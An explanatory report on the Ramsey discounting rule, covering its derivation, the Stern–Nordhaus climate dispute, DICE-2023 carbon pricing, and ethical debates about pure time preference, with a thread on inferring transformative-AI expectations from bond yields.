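# The Ramsey rule in climate discounting and in forecasts of AI from interest rates

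## What is the Ramsey rule and what do its terms mean?

The Ramsey rule, r = δ + ηg, is an equation from the economics of saving. Here r is the real interest rate (the interest rate after inflation), δ is the rate at which people discount the future merely because it is later, η measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people grow richer, and g is the growth rate of consumption per person. Climate economists use the rule to compare the cost of cutting emissions now with the value of preventing damage decades or centuries later. Since 2023, several economists have also used it to study whether investors expect transformative AI, meaning AI that raises economic growth to about 30% a year or causes human extinction. They can use the prices of long-term bonds, which reflect how much investors value money decades from now relative to money today. The rule applies to both questions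 because both depend on what future consumption is worth in terms of consumption today.

The rule is named after Frank Ramsey, a Cambridge mathematician and philosopher who asked in 1928 how much of its income a nation should save. He considered an infinite future, but the equation can be derived using just two years.

### Deriving the rule from one choice

Take a person who consumes c₀ this year and c₁ next year. She judges the two years together by adding up utility, a number that stands for wellbeing, and she gives next year's utility slightly less weight:

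W = u(c₀) + u(c₁)/(1 + δ)

Economists usually give utility the form u(c) = c^(1−η)/(1−η), which becomes the logarithm of c when η = 1. The derivation uses only the slope of this function, c^(−η). The slope is marginal utility, the wellbeing that one small extra unit of consumption brings. It falls as c rises, and falls faster when η is larger.

Suppose she can lend one small unit this year and get back 1 + r units next year. Lending costs her c₀^(−η) of wellbeing now. It brings her (1 + r) × c₁^(−η)/(1 + δ) next year, as valued today. If the gain exceeds the cost she ought to lend more, and as she does so c₀ shrinks and c₁ grows, which makes the next unit dearer to give up and less useful to receive. She stops when cost and gain are equal:

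1 + r = (1 + δ) × (c₁/c₀)^η = (1 + δ)(1 + g)^η

Taking logarithms of both sides turns the product into a sum. For small rates, the logarithm of 1 + x is very nearly x, which gives r = δ + ηg.

With δ = 1%, η = 1 and g = 2%, the Ramsey rule gives r = 3%. The exact two-period formula gives 3.02%, so the rule is a close approximation at ordinary growth rates. At 30% growth, the rule still comes close if η = 1, giving 31% against an exact 31.3%. If η = 2, it gives 61%, while the exact formula gives about 71%. The two formulas agree if all the rates compound continuously, as the rule assumes.

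The derivation also treats next year's consumption as known. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, give the standard extension for uncertain growth, in which growth follows a lognormal distribution and the rule gains a third term:

r = δ + ηg − ½η² × (variance of growth)

People who are unsure how rich they will be save extra in case things go badly, which pushes the interest rate down. For ordinary uncertainty the effect is small. If η = 2 and growth has a standard deviation of 3 percentage points, the uncertainty term lowers r by 0.18 points. A standard deviation of 15 points would lower it by 4.5 points, so somebody who is unsure whether AI will transform the economy has more reason to keep the term than somebody forecasting a normal decade.

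### What δ, η and g stand for

Pure time preference, δ, applies to wellbeing itself. At δ = 1%, a given amount of wellbeing a century from now counts for about 37% of the same amount today, however rich or poor the person who has it. Many authors also include in δ the yearly chance that nobody will be alive to enjoy the future. A 1% yearly chance of extinction has the same effect on the calculation as a 1% time preference, because it reduces the wellbeing one can expect next year by 1%. But the justifications differ, so two economists can use the same δ for unrelated reasons. The philosopher Hilary Greaves notes in a survey of the field (Greaves (2017), in *Discounting for Public Policy*) that the 0.1% in Nicholas Stern's climate review is a discount for extinction risk and contains no pure time preference. The extinction component is very important in the AI literature, since it is how a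 fear of extinction affects the interest rate.

Growth, g, is the only purely factual term on the right-hand side, though nobody knows its future value. It is the growth rate of consumption per person, so population growth alone does not raise it.

The curvature of utility, η, is the percentage by which the value of an extra unit of consumption falls when consumption rises by one percent. If consumption doubles, an extra unit is worth 1/2 as much as before at η = 1 and 1/4 as much at η = 2. If consumption rises tenfold, the fractions are 1/10 and 1/100. At η = 0, an extra unit is worth the same to everybody, however much they consume, so growth no longer affects the discount rate.

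Those fractions give the share of its value that an extra unit of consumption keeps when consumption doubles, and ηg gives the yearly rate at which that value falls. Consumption that grows at 2% a year doubles in about 35 years. With η = 2, an extra unit is then worth a quarter of what it was worth at the start, which is also what remains after 35 years of decline at ηg = 4% a year. At 30% growth, consumption doubles and the value falls to a quarter in under three years.

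### One number with three jobs

In the derivation, η governs how willing a person is to shift consumption between this year and next. In the standard model, it also determines how much people dislike risk and how much inequality between people at the same time matters. Greaves distinguishes these three roles.

η determines how much people shift consumption over time in response to the interest rate. The rule can be rearranged as g = (r − δ)/η. When the interest rate rises by one point, people choose to have their consumption grow 1/η points faster, which is one point at η = 1 and half a point at η = 2. Economists call 1/η the elasticity of intertemporal substitution. When η is high, people prefer steady consumption, and only a large change in the interest rate moves them far from it.

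The same curve also describes attitudes to risk and inequality. Greaves compares a sure $100 with an even chance of $50 or $150. Somebody with η = 1 would find the gamble as good as a sure $87, and somebody with η = 2 would find it as good as a sure $75. For inequality, suppose one person consumes twice as much as another, and some money is lost in a transfer from the richer to the poorer. The transfer does good overall if more than half of the money arrives when η = 1, or more than a quarter when η = 2.

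η plays all three roles only because the model uses a single utility function and adds up its values across years, possible outcomes and people. As Greaves points out, someone can coherently mind risk only a little and inequality a great deal, and economists have built models that give each attitude its own parameter. Chow and colleagues, reviewing this work, note that when models separate risk from time, the link between growth and the interest rate still depends on people's willingness to shift consumption over time. So an η inferred from, say, how much insurance people buy may be the wrong one to put into the Ramsey rule, even if it measures risk aversion accurately.

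### Two discount rates, and present value

"The discount rate" can mean either δ, the rate on wellbeing, or r, the rate on consumption, the things money buys. Heal (2008), in *Climate Economics*, complains that people often confuse the two, and points out that a time preference of zero does not make r zero. If δ = 0, η = 1 and g = 2%, r is still 2%, because people in the future will be richer and will get less out of an extra unit of consumption. The rule can also give a negative r when δ is positive. If consumption shrank by 1% a year, with δ = 1% and η = 2, r would be −1%, and a unit of consumption would be worth more later than now. Heal thinks this is possible for at least some kinds of consumption in a badly damaged climate.

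To turn a rate into a value, multiply. A benefit of X units of consumption that arrives T years from now has a present value of

X × e^(−rT)

where e is about 2.718. The formula assumes that r stays constant. For a benefit of $1,000 it gives:

| Rate r | After 10 years | After 30 years | After 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | $905 | $741 | $368 |
| 3% | $741 | $407 | $50 |
| 5% | $607 | $223 | $7 |

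The choice of discount rate matters moderately over ten years and far more over a century, when a benefit discounted at 1% is worth more than fifty times as much as the same benefit discounted at 5%. In the running example (δ = 1%, η = 1, g = 2%), wellbeing in a hundred years counts for 37% as much as wellbeing now, while consumption counts for 5% as much. Consumption is discounted more because growth would make people about seven times richer by then, so an extra unit would do each of them about a seventh as much good.

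Heal advises using r for a project too small to change the economy's path, because growth can then be taken as given. In a model of the whole economy, saving and climate policy determine growth, so δ and η are inputs and r is an output. The derivation above also applies only to small changes, because it considered just one small unit.

Bond prices also follow the present-value formula. An inflation-linked bond that pays one unit in 30 years and nothing before then sells for e^(−30r), where r is its real yield. If the yield rises by one percentage point, the price falls by about 26%.

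### Running the equation in two directions

Climate economists use the rule to calculate r from δ, η and g, then use r to weigh future damage against present cost. Greaves attributes the disagreement between Stern and William Nordhaus over climate policy almost entirely to their discount rates, which were 1.4% for Stern and 5% for Nordhaus.

AI forecasters start from the other end. They take r from the bond market, assume values for δ and η, and solve for the growth that investors must be expecting:

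g = (r − δ)/η

A yield of 3% with δ = 1% implies expected growth of 2% if η = 1, 1% if η = 2, and 4% if η = 0.5. A higher η therefore lowers the growth a forecaster infers from a given yield, whereas it raises the discount rate a climate economist calculates, provided growth is positive.

The reverse use is also difficult because one yield cannot determine both expected growth and the risk of extinction. Investors who expect fast growth and investors who fear extinction both have less reason to save, and both push r up. *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2026) measures changes in yields around 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 on which leading laboratories released new AI models. Yields fell on average. The paper assumes that η, which is also the coefficient of relative risk aversion, is 2. Under that assumption, the average fall is consistent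 with a drop of 0.049 percentage points in expected yearly growth, a drop of 0.098 percentage points in the yearly chance of an extreme outcome such as extinction, or some mixture. The second number is twice the first because η is 2.

Forecasters, unlike planners, must also assume that the market interest rate equals the rate given by the Ramsey rule. A planner can use the rule to test whether a project is worth its cost even in an economy whose interest rates are quite different. Greaves gives the example of a society that saves too little, so its return on investment is higher than the rule's rate. A project there can pass the test, meaning it is better than consuming the money today, even though some other investment would be better still. Heal lists the conditions needed for the return on capital to match the rule's rate: no pollution or other costs that fall on third parties, no public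 goods, no taxes that create a gap between returns, perfect foresight, and markets that clear at every date. No actual economy meets all of them. The inference from bond yields can survive some departures from these conditions, but how many, and how large, is an open question.

### A warning about σ

The AI papers use σ where this text uses η, but its meaning changes between versions of the same argument. In an essay posted in January 2023, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish write the rule as r = ρ + σg, so σ is η and ρ is δ. In the paper that grew out of it, dated November 2023, they write r = ρ + (1/σ)g, where σ is the elasticity of intertemporal substitution, 1/η. Both versions illustrate the rule with σ = 1 and ρ = 1%, for which both formulas give a rate of 31% when growth is 30%. With σ = 2, the first formula would give 61% and the second 16%. The range of 0.2 to 2 cited for σ in the later paper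 corresponds to an η between 0.5 and 5.

The later paper also uses δ for the chance of dying or surviving from one period to the next. In this report, η always means curvature, and δ always means the yearly discount on wellbeing, including the chance of extinction if an author includes it in δ.

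## How did Stern and Nordhaus get such different climate advice from one equation?

In October 2006 the British government published the *Stern Review on the Economics of Climate Change*, which it had commissioned from the economist Nicholas Stern. Stern advised governments to hold greenhouse gases in the atmosphere at about 550 parts per million of CO2-equivalent, a unit that counts each gas by its warming effect. The level was then about 430, up from 280 before the Industrial Revolution. Staying at 550 would mean cutting emissions by roughly 3% a year, starting almost immediately. Most economists who had modelled the problem, notably William Nordhaus of Yale, instead recommended a "climate policy ramp" of small cuts at first and much larger ones later, with concentrations passing 600 within the century.

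Stern's and Nordhaus's plans differ mainly in timing. Weitzman (2007), in *A Review of The Stern Review on the Economics of Climate Change*, puts expected warming in a century at about 2°C on Stern's plan and 2.5°C on Nordhaus's ramp, though on the ramp it keeps rising afterwards. He explains that the cheapest way to keep the stock of greenhouse gases under a limit is a carbon price that rises at about the rate of interest. At Nordhaus's 5.5%, such a price doubles every 13 years, so it can start low, while at Stern's 1.4% it takes 50 years to double, so it has to start high.

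### Three sets of numbers

The table shows the values Stern and Nordhaus used in r = δ + ηg. The Nordhaus row comes from the 2007 version of DICE, his model of the climate and the economy. The third row is the Harvard economist Weitzman's rough guess at what most of his colleagues would find reasonable. He called it a "trio of twos" and did not defend it with citations.

| | δ | η | g | r | $1 of damage in 100 years, valued today |
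|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stern Review | 0.1% | 1 | 1.3% | 1.4% | 25 cents |
| DICE, 2007 version | 1.5% | 2 | 2% | 5.5% | 0.4 cents |
| Weitzman's "trio of twos" | 2% | 2 | 2% | 6% | 0.25 cents |

The last column uses the present-value formula e^(−rT) with T = 100. Weitzman points out that raising r from 1.4% to 6% shrinks the present value of a loss a century away by a factor of one hundred. Two economists who agreed on every physical consequence of warming but used these two rates would be as far apart as if they used the same rate and their damage estimates differed a hundredfold.

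Greaves gives 5% for Nordhaus, slightly below the 5.5% in the table, which is the rate while growth is 2%. DICE has no single discount rate, because growth slows over time in the model and r falls with it.

Stern chose δ on ethical grounds, an approach called prescriptive calibration. He held that wellbeing should count the same whenever it occurs, apart from an allowance for the risk of extinction. Nordhaus used descriptive calibration, choosing δ and η so that the rule would reproduce the return investors earn on capital.

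People misread Stern's 0.1% almost immediately. In December 2006 the Australian economist John Quiggin complained, in *reviewing the stern review again*, that a *New York Times* article by the economist Hal Varian described Stern's method correctly in one place but elsewhere implied that a near-zero rate of pure time preference meant a near-zero discount rate for money. Heal complains of the same confusion between δ and r. A dollar of damage a century from now would be worth 90 cents today at a discount rate of 0.1%, but it is worth 25 cents at Stern's actual rate of 1.4%.

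Despite the attention paid to δ, it accounts for only 1.4 of the 4.1 percentage points between Stern's r and Nordhaus's. The other 2.7 come from the product ηg, which is 1.3% for Stern and 4% for Nordhaus. If Stern had kept his η and g and adopted Nordhaus's δ, his rate would have been 2.8%, and the dollar of damage would have been worth 6 cents. Adopting only Nordhaus's η gives 2.7% and 7 cents, and adopting only his higher growth rate gives 2.1% and 12 cents. All three changes together give 5.5% and 0.4 cents.

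### One project, judged three ways

Weitzman strips the dispute down to a single project. Suppose the world gives up 1% of its income this year, and in return avoids a loss of 5% of its income a century from now. Both percentages are roughly Stern's. Income grows by a factor of e^(100g) in the meantime, so 5% of it becomes a larger sum of money, while discounting shrinks that sum by a factor of e^(−100r). The benefit per dollar of cost is therefore

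5 × e^(100(g − r))

By the Ramsey rule, r − g = δ + (η − 1)g. Stern sets η to 1, so the growth term disappears and r − g equals δ, which is 0.1%. The project then returns $4.50 for each dollar spent, whatever the growth rate. With the trio of twos, r − g is 4% and the project returns about 9 cents. With the DICE values, it returns 15 cents.

Growth cancels out when η = 1. A richer world loses more dollars, since the damage is a fixed share of its income, but each dollar lost does proportionally less harm. Quiggin similarly describes Stern's approach as giving a 1% change in income roughly the same value whenever it comes and whoever receives it. Weitzman says choosing η = 1 is "stacking the deck" in favour of the project, and that 1 lies at the very bottom of the range most economists would consider.

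The project breaks even when δ + (η − 1)g is about 1.6%, which is ln 5 divided by 100. Raising Stern's δ to 1.5% while leaving η at 1 gives 1.5%, so the project still narrowly passes. Raising η to 2 while leaving δ at 0.1% gives 1.4% at Stern's growth rate, and the project narrowly passes again. With the same δ and η but 2% growth, the result is 2.1% and the project fails. So in this example, at Stern's growth rate, neither of Nordhaus's preference parameters alone would have overturned Stern's conclusion.

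Weitzman thought Stern's damage estimate was high, since the usual range was 0 to 3% of income, and his cost estimate low by perhaps a factor of two. These objections don't matter much at Stern's discount rate, where the project still returns about $1.36 per dollar with damages of 3% and costs of 2%. They don't matter much at 6% either, because the project fails even with much larger damages. Stern also considered catastrophes in later centuries that might cost 20 to 35% of income. Even if a 35% loss came after only a hundred years, spending 1% of income now to prevent it would return just 64 cents per dollar at 6%.

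Comparing the two at a single date a century away understates the gap, because warming does damage for much longer than that. If a loss takes the same share of income every year forever and r − g is 0.1%, half of its present value comes from losses more than 690 years in the future. With the DICE values, half comes from the first 20 years. Stern's near-zero δ gives enormous weight to centuries about which we know almost nothing, and a critic can fairly ask whether a model of damages can be trusted at all that far out. Nordhaus's numbers have the opposite defect, if it is one, because nothing that happens after about 2150 could affect the recommended policy very much.

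### Nordhaus reruns his model with Stern's values

Calculations like these treat growth as given, but DICE, the Dynamic Integrated model of Climate and the Economy, does not. It represents the world as one economy whose output goes to consumption, ordinary investment or cutting emissions. Given δ and η, the computer searches for the path that maximises total discounted utility, and the carbon price along that path is the optimal one.

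The model let Nordhaus test what was responsible for Stern's conclusions while holding the climate science and the damage estimates fixed. Nordhaus (2007), in *A Review of the Stern Review on the Economics of Climate Change*, solved the model three times and compared the optimal carbon price for 2015, in dollars per ton of carbon:

| Run | δ | η | Optimal price in 2015 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nordhaus's own values | 1.5% | 2 | about $35 |
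| Stern's values | 0.1% | 1 | about $360 |
| Stern's δ, with η raised to match market returns | 0.1% | between 2.5 and 3 | about $36 |

A ton of carbon makes about 3.67 tons of carbon dioxide, so these prices come to roughly $10, $98 and $10 per ton of CO2. The second run uses Stern's δ and η in Nordhaus's model, and the price rises about tenfold. With those values, Nordhaus would have found a case for action roughly as urgent as Stern's.

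The third run keeps the 0.1% time discount rate, so it treats future generations exactly as Stern wanted. It changes only η, and the price falls almost all the way back. Nordhaus concluded that the Review depends on a "near-zero time discount rate combined with a specific utility function", and the utility function matters as much as the discount rate.

This is because, apart from growth, the optimal price depends on δ and η almost entirely through r. At 2% growth, an η of 2.7 adds 5.4 points to the discount rate, enough to offset the lower δ in the third run. The match isn't exact because growth slows over time in the model, and the discount rate then falls faster in the run with the higher η. Suppose growth is 2% for fifty years and then 1% for fifty more. A dollar of damage at the end is worth 1.1 cents today with Nordhaus's values, 1.6 cents in the third run, and 20 cents with Stern's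 values. The third run gives distant damage slightly more weight than the first, but by the time the two rates diverge, discounting has already reduced the value of most of that damage to nearly nothing.

Nordhaus showed that someone can accept Stern's view of future generations and still end up with Nordhaus's policy. He did not show that market returns are the right thing to match. Stern could answer that the third run relies on an extreme view of inequality to get its low price. At η = 2.7, a unit of consumption is worth only about 15% as much to someone who is twice as rich. A separate dispute concerned whether an η that high is plausible and what it would imply for saving.

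### Why the interest rate can't pick out one pair

The third run worked because of a simple feature of the Ramsey rule. It is one equation with two unknown preferences in it. An economist who observes r and g learns the value of δ + ηg, and every pair of values with that sum fits the data equally well. At 2% growth, the pairs that give r = 5.5% satisfy

δ + 2η = 5.5

with δ in percentage points. This is a straight line: every increase of 1 in η has to come with a fall of two percentage points in δ. Nordhaus's pair is on it, and so is the pair from his third run. So is a person with η = 1 who cares 3.5% less about wellbeing for every year of delay, which would be an extraordinary view to hold about other people's children. Weitzman makes the same point about his 6%. He gets it from δ = 2% and η = 2, and says that δ = 1% with η = 2.5, or δ = 0 with η = 3, would be just as reasonable.

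The pairs agree about a world with 2% growth and disagree about every other one:

| δ | η | r at 1% growth | r at 2% growth | r at 4% growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 2.7 | 2.8% | 5.5% | 10.9% |
| 1.5% | 2 | 3.5% | 5.5% | 9.5% |
| 3.5% | 1 | 4.5% | 5.5% | 7.5% |

In principle, an economist could tell them apart by comparing two periods with different growth rates. If r were 5.5% when growth was 2% and 3.5% when growth was 1%, the change in r divided by the change in g would give η = 2, and so δ = 1.5%. If r had fallen only to 4.5%, the answer would be η = 1 and δ = 3.5%. But this works only if preferences were the same in both periods and nothing besides growth moved the interest rate. Interest rates also respond to wars, central banks and how many people are saving for retirement, so a one-point difference in growth between two decades gives a very noisy estimate of η.

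Descriptive calibration therefore supplies only one number, r. It doesn't tell an economist how much people care about the future for its own sake, because the split between δ and η has to come from convention, ethics, or other evidence, such as studies of risk-taking. The split hardly matters for a climate policy designed for a world that keeps growing at about 2%, as the third run showed, but it matters a lot if the policy has to work in a future with very different growth.

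Markets have more than one r, because safe government bonds pay much less than shares or factories do. Nordhaus matched the higher return, reasoning that money spent on cutting emissions could have gone into ordinary investment instead. Matching the return on safe bonds would give a lower value for δ + ηg, and so a different line of pairs of δ and η.

### Stern's reply

Stern and his colleagues replied that critics had made too much of the discount rate. They said their estimate of the cost of inaction rested first on a detailed survey of physical effects worldwide, such as changes in the water cycle, sea-level rise and extreme weather. They noted that the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change had since backed their account of the climate, and that the International Energy Agency had approved of their estimates of the cost of cutting emissions.

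Stern's team also treated risk differently from most earlier studies. They ran a climate-economy model called PAGE many times with different assumptions about the climate and the damage, calculated total discounted utility in each run, and averaged the results. They then found the starting level of consumption that, growing at a guaranteed 1.3% a year, would give the same utility as that average, and compared it with the level for a world without climate damage. Because extra consumption adds less utility the richer people are, a run in which people end up poorer lowers the average by more than a run in which they end up richer by the same amount raises it. Averaging the damages before calculating utility would have missed this effect.

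Weitzman found the connection between PAGE and Stern's recommendations "elusive", and he objected that Stern used a model and then declined to be bound by it. But he thought Stern had a point about risk. He argued that spending on climate policy is more like buying insurance against a small chance of ruin than like moving consumption from one generation to another, and that a proper treatment of this idea might justify some of Stern's conclusions. He summarised the majority view as favouring a gradual approach, but he did not claim that the majority had treated uncertainty correctly.

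How much do damages matter, compared with discounting? Nordhaus's later work allows a fairly direct comparison. Barrage and Nordhaus (2024), in *Policies, projections, and the social cost of carbon*, give results from DICE-2023, a revised version of the model. The social cost of carbon is the present value of all the harm done by one extra ton of CO2. When they replaced their own damage estimate, a loss of 3.1% of output at 3°C of warming, with one about three times as large, the figure for 2020 rose from $50 to $124. When they instead fixed the discount rate at various levels, they got:

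| Constant discount rate | 5% | 4% | 3% | 2% | 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Social cost of carbon in 2020, per ton of CO2 | $32 | $49 | $87 | $176 | $485 |

Tripling the damage therefore has about the same effect as cutting a 4% discount rate to between 2% and 3%. Stern was right that damages also affect the result, but they matter less than the choice between his discount rate and Nordhaus's, since going from 5% to 1% multiplies the price by 15. A rate of 1.4% would put the price well above $176. The comparison also partly supports Stern's target, because in DICE-2023 keeping warming below 2°C passes the cost-benefit test with either the larger damages or a 2% discount rate.

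### What DICE uses now

Nordhaus kept his 2007 value of δ = 1.5% in the 2013 and 2016 versions of DICE but lowered η to 1.45, which gives a rate of 4.4% at 2% growth. In DICE-2023, he and the economist Lint Barrage restructured the calculation to start from a risk-free interest rate of 2%, which they take from historical data, and add a premium for risk.

The premium depends on the climate beta, which measures how closely the returns on climate investments rise and fall with the economy. If cutting emissions brought most of its benefits when the world was already rich, it would be a risky investment, like shares, and would have to earn a similar return. Barrage and Nordhaus put the premium on economy-wide risk at 5 percentage points and the climate beta at 0.5. Multiplying these gives 2.5 points, and adding the risk-free rate of 2% gives a near-term rate of 4.5%.

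The code published with DICE-2023 sets δ at 0.1% and η at 0.95. At 2% growth, the Ramsey rule then gives a risk-free rate of 0.1 + 0.95 × 2 = 2.0%. These preference parameters are almost identical to Stern's, so the remaining difference between his 1.4% discount rate and the 4.5% in DICE-2023 comes mostly from the risk premium and partly from growth. Barrage and Nordhaus also let the rate decline over time. They assume that average growth over the coming decades is uncertain, with a standard deviation of one percentage point. This lowers the discount rate, as the uncertainty term in the extended Ramsey rule does, but the reduction grows with the horizon because an error in the average growth rate compounds. With η near 1, the reduction is about half a percentage point after a century.

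The recommended carbon price for 2020 is now $50 per ton of CO2 on the optimal path. Under current policies the social cost is higher, at $66, because there is more warming and each extra ton does more harm. In the 2007 model the optimal price was about $10 for 2015, so it has risen roughly fourfold after inflation. It is still well below the $98 that the 2007 model produced with Stern's values, which is about $130 in 2019 dollars.

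Discounting explains only part of the rise in the social cost of carbon. Barrage and Nordhaus roughly doubled the damage coefficient from the 2016 version, partly to allow for climate tipping points and partly as a judgment about effects that nobody has measured. They say this greatly increased the social cost of carbon. They also replaced the part of the model that describes how oceans and forests absorb carbon, because the older version did not allow for their absorbing a smaller share as emissions build up.

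Models built by different groups now give similar carbon prices when they use similar discount rates. *Comprehensive evidence implies a higher social cost of CO2* (2022) gives a mean of $185 per ton with a near-term risk-free rate of 2%, and DICE-2023 gives $176 at a constant 2%, even though the two models use different damage estimates and projections. The discounting methods differ slightly, and the range around the $185 is wide, from $44 to $413. Still, Barrage and Nordhaus found the general agreement surprising, and it suggests that the discount rate accounts for much of the spread in published estimates.

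The carbon price depends heavily on the climate beta. If the beta were 0, because the benefits of cutting emissions were unrelated to how well the economy was doing, the near-term discount rate would be 2% instead of 4.5%, and the carbon price would be closer to $176 than to $50. Barrage and Nordhaus acknowledge that the evidence for the beta is thin, and that economists have never satisfactorily explained why shares earn so much more than bonds.

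## Should pure time preference be observed or chosen on ethical grounds?

Stern and the 2023 version of DICE both use a δ of 0.1%, but Stern based it on an estimate of the chance that humanity dies out, while Barrage and Nordhaus chose it to fit an observed interest rate. The dispute is therefore about both the size of δ and what kind of evidence could settle it.

The two positions are usually called prescriptive and descriptive, names that come from a chapter the economist Kenneth Arrow wrote with five co-authors for the 1996 report of the United Nations' Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC). The IPCC's *Fourth Assessment Report* (2007) used the same labels. In *A Philosopher's Guide to Discounting* (2021), the philosopher Kian Mintz-Woo defines a descriptivist as someone who takes the parameters from preferences that individuals state or reveal, and a prescriptivist as someone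 who also admits other considerations, such as moral theory or the preferences people have for society as a whole.

The two methods tend to give different numbers. The IPCC's 1996 *Summary for Policymakers* gives a range of 0.5% to 3% for discount rates built up from time preference and growth, and 3% to 6% for rates taken from the returns on long-term, risk-free public investments. But the method does not determine the number, and a rate copied from the market can also be very low. Arrow (1995) observed in *Intergenerational Equity and the Rate of Discount in Long-Term Social Investment* that an investor who avoided nearly all risk by holding short-term US Treasury bills would have earned about 1% a year after inflation between 1889 and 1978. Arrow himself argued on ethical grounds and arrived at a higher discount rate of 3% to 4%, with δ of about 1%.

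### The case for counting every generation equally

Cost-benefit analysis of a new road or hospital gives the same weight to everybody alive, and Arrow asks why people who live later should not get the same weight. A moral judgment that treats two people differently must rest on a relevant difference between them, such as wealth, desert or need, and being born in 2090 doesn't seem to be one. This requirement, which philosophers call universalizability, leads fairly directly to δ = 0, apart from an allowance for the risk of extinction.

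Suppose two people live identical lives, the second born seventy years after the first. At δ = 1.5%, the second life counts for about 35% of the first. A life five hundred years later counts for less than one part in 1,800, so a planner would let about 1,800 people die in the twenty-sixth century to save one person now. The growth term ηg can't justify this, because it adjusts for later people being richer, and here they are not.

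British economists of the early twentieth century scorned pure time preference, and Arrow collects their judgments. Ramsey called it "ethically indefensible" and blamed it on a weak imagination. Arthur Pigou attributed it to a defective "telescopic faculty", and Roy Harrod called it a polite name for rapacity. Robert Solow, an American, said in 1974 that people making a solemn collective decision should act as if the rate were zero. The philosopher John Broome applied the same reasoning to the climate in *Counting the Cost of Global Warming* (1992), and Stern's review followed this tradition.

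Governments sometimes act on the principle. Arrow gives the example of nuclear waste, for which regulators require the chance of a leak to stay very small for ten thousand years. Ordinary discounting would not justify such a rule, because even a modest discount rate gives almost no weight to deaths more than a few hundred years away.

The economist Thomas Schelling made an argument that supports part of Ramsey's view and undermines another part. He argued that impatience is a person's wish to have her own consumption sooner. Someone who cares little about strangers two centuries from now isn't impatient, since she won't be there to enjoy their consumption. Her δ reflects how altruistic she is toward them. If Schelling is right, economists can't dismiss a positive δ between generations as a failure of imagination, nor can they measure it by watching how people save for their own retirement.

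### What Stern's 0.1% means

Stern held that a future generation, if it exists, has the same claim on our attention as the present one. His 0.1% is the yearly chance that it won't exist. Over a century, the chance of extinction this implies is

1 − e^(−0.001 × 100) ≈ 9.5%

The 0.1% is a factual estimate, and in principle Stern and a critic could disagree about it while agreeing completely on ethics.

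| Yearly chance of extinction | Chance within 100 years |
|---|---|
| 0.1% (Stern) | 9.5% |
| 0.5% | 39% |
| 0.7% | 50% |
| 1% | 63% |
| 1.5% (Nordhaus's δ in 2007, if it were all extinction risk) | 78% |

The last row shows that extinction risk can account for only a small part of an ordinary δ. An economist who defended 1.5% on these grounds alone would have to believe that humanity will more likely than not be extinct within fifty years.

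The Stern team worried that 0.1% might be too high, since a species that had always faced that risk would be unlikely to have lasted so long. In *Ethics of the Discount Rate in the Stern Review* (2007), the Oxford economists Wilfred Beckerman and Cameron Hepburn replied that humanity has had the means to destroy itself for only a tiny part of its history, so its past survival is weak evidence about the present risk. They cite Martin Rees, then Britain's Astronomer Royal, who put the odds that civilisation would survive the century at no better than even. If Rees meant extinction, and if climate policy could not affect the risk, δ would be about 0.7%. Beckerman and Hepburn regard all such figures as extremely speculative.

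An allowance for extinction risk belongs in δ only for dangers that the policy leaves unchanged. If cutting emissions makes extinction less likely, that is one of the policy's benefits, and a planner who includes it in the discount rate counts it as a reason to do less. Catastrophes that leave survivors instead make future people poorer, which lowers g and makes an extra unit of consumption for those people worth more.

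Mintz-Woo thinks Stern's reasoning leads to a higher δ. Extinction is only one of many outside events that could stop a policy from delivering its benefits. A city might abandon the coast that a sea wall protects, for instance, or a new technology might make the wall useless. If Stern allows for one such event, he should allow for them all. That seems right for the average project, but these other risks vary a lot between projects, while extinction would end the benefits of all of them. An analyst could instead account for the other risks by reducing each project's expected benefits, and use the same δ for every project.

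### How much would impartiality ask of the living?

Arrow found the argument for δ = 0 reasonable but rejected it because of what it would require people to give up. He relied on a result by Tjalling Koopmans, who himself had an ethical preference for neutrality between generations. Suppose only the first generation can make an investment, and it yields a small return to every later generation forever. Without time preference, any sacrifice by the first generation is worthwhile, because its loss is finite and infinitely many generations gain, so however much it gives up, it ought to give up more.

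How much people should sacrifice for the future depends heavily on δ. Suppose everybody has the same income, η = 1, and people in the first year can buy a permanent yearly gain equal to 1% of whatever they give up. With δ = 0, they should give up nearly everything. With Stern's 0.1%, the discounted gains are ten times the sacrifice, and people should give up about 90% of the year's income. With δ = 1%, the discounted gains just equal the sacrifice, and people should give up nothing.

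An obvious objection is that no such investment exists, least of all one open to a single generation. Arrow answers that an acceptable set of values should give acceptable advice in any physically possible situation. In his second version, the investment is available every year. Output is a fixed fraction α of the capital stock and saving is the only source of growth, so r = α. The Ramsey rule with δ = 0 then gives g = α/η. For capital to grow at rate g, people must save a share g/α of their income, which equals 1/η. Ramsey derived this saving rate in 1928 and remarked that it was far above what anyone would normally suggest. Arrow and his IPCC co-authors found estimates of η of 1.5 or less, which would mean saving at least two-thirds of income. Arrow called that an unacceptable strain on the present generation.

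It is less clear that δ is to blame. With a positive δ in the same model, the saving rate becomes

(1/η) × (1 − δ/α)

If η = 1.5 and capital returns 5%, raising δ from zero to Arrow's 1% lowers the optimal saving rate from 67% to 53%, which would still be intolerable. A saving rate of 25% would require a δ of about 3%. Arrow proposed 1% "very tentatively", and that figure doesn't follow from the saving argument.

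Most of the trouble comes from the assumption that all growth has to be paid for by saving. Suppose instead that technical progress raises income per person by 2% a year, that the owners of capital receive 30% of income, and that 5% of capital wears out each year. In the standard growth model, with a constant population, the best saving rate in the long run is

0.3 × (g + 5%)/(r + 5%)

With δ = 0 and η = 1.5, r is 3% and the saving rate is about 26%, compared with about 23% when δ = 1%. Many countries save that much. In an economy like this one, treating generations equally wouldn't ruin the present generation, so Arrow's objection is strong only against someone who insists that δ = 0 must lead to sensible policy in every imaginable economy.

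### Special duties to one's own generation

Another defence of a positive δ, which doesn't rely on an extreme saving rate, starts from partiality. Many people think a parent may put her own child ahead of a stranger's while accepting that the two children matter equally. Philosophers call such views agent-relative, because what someone ought to do depends on her relationship to the people affected. Beckerman and Hepburn trace the idea to David Hume, who observed that a man naturally loves his children most, then his nephews, then his cousins, then strangers, and that our ordinary sense of duty follows the same order.

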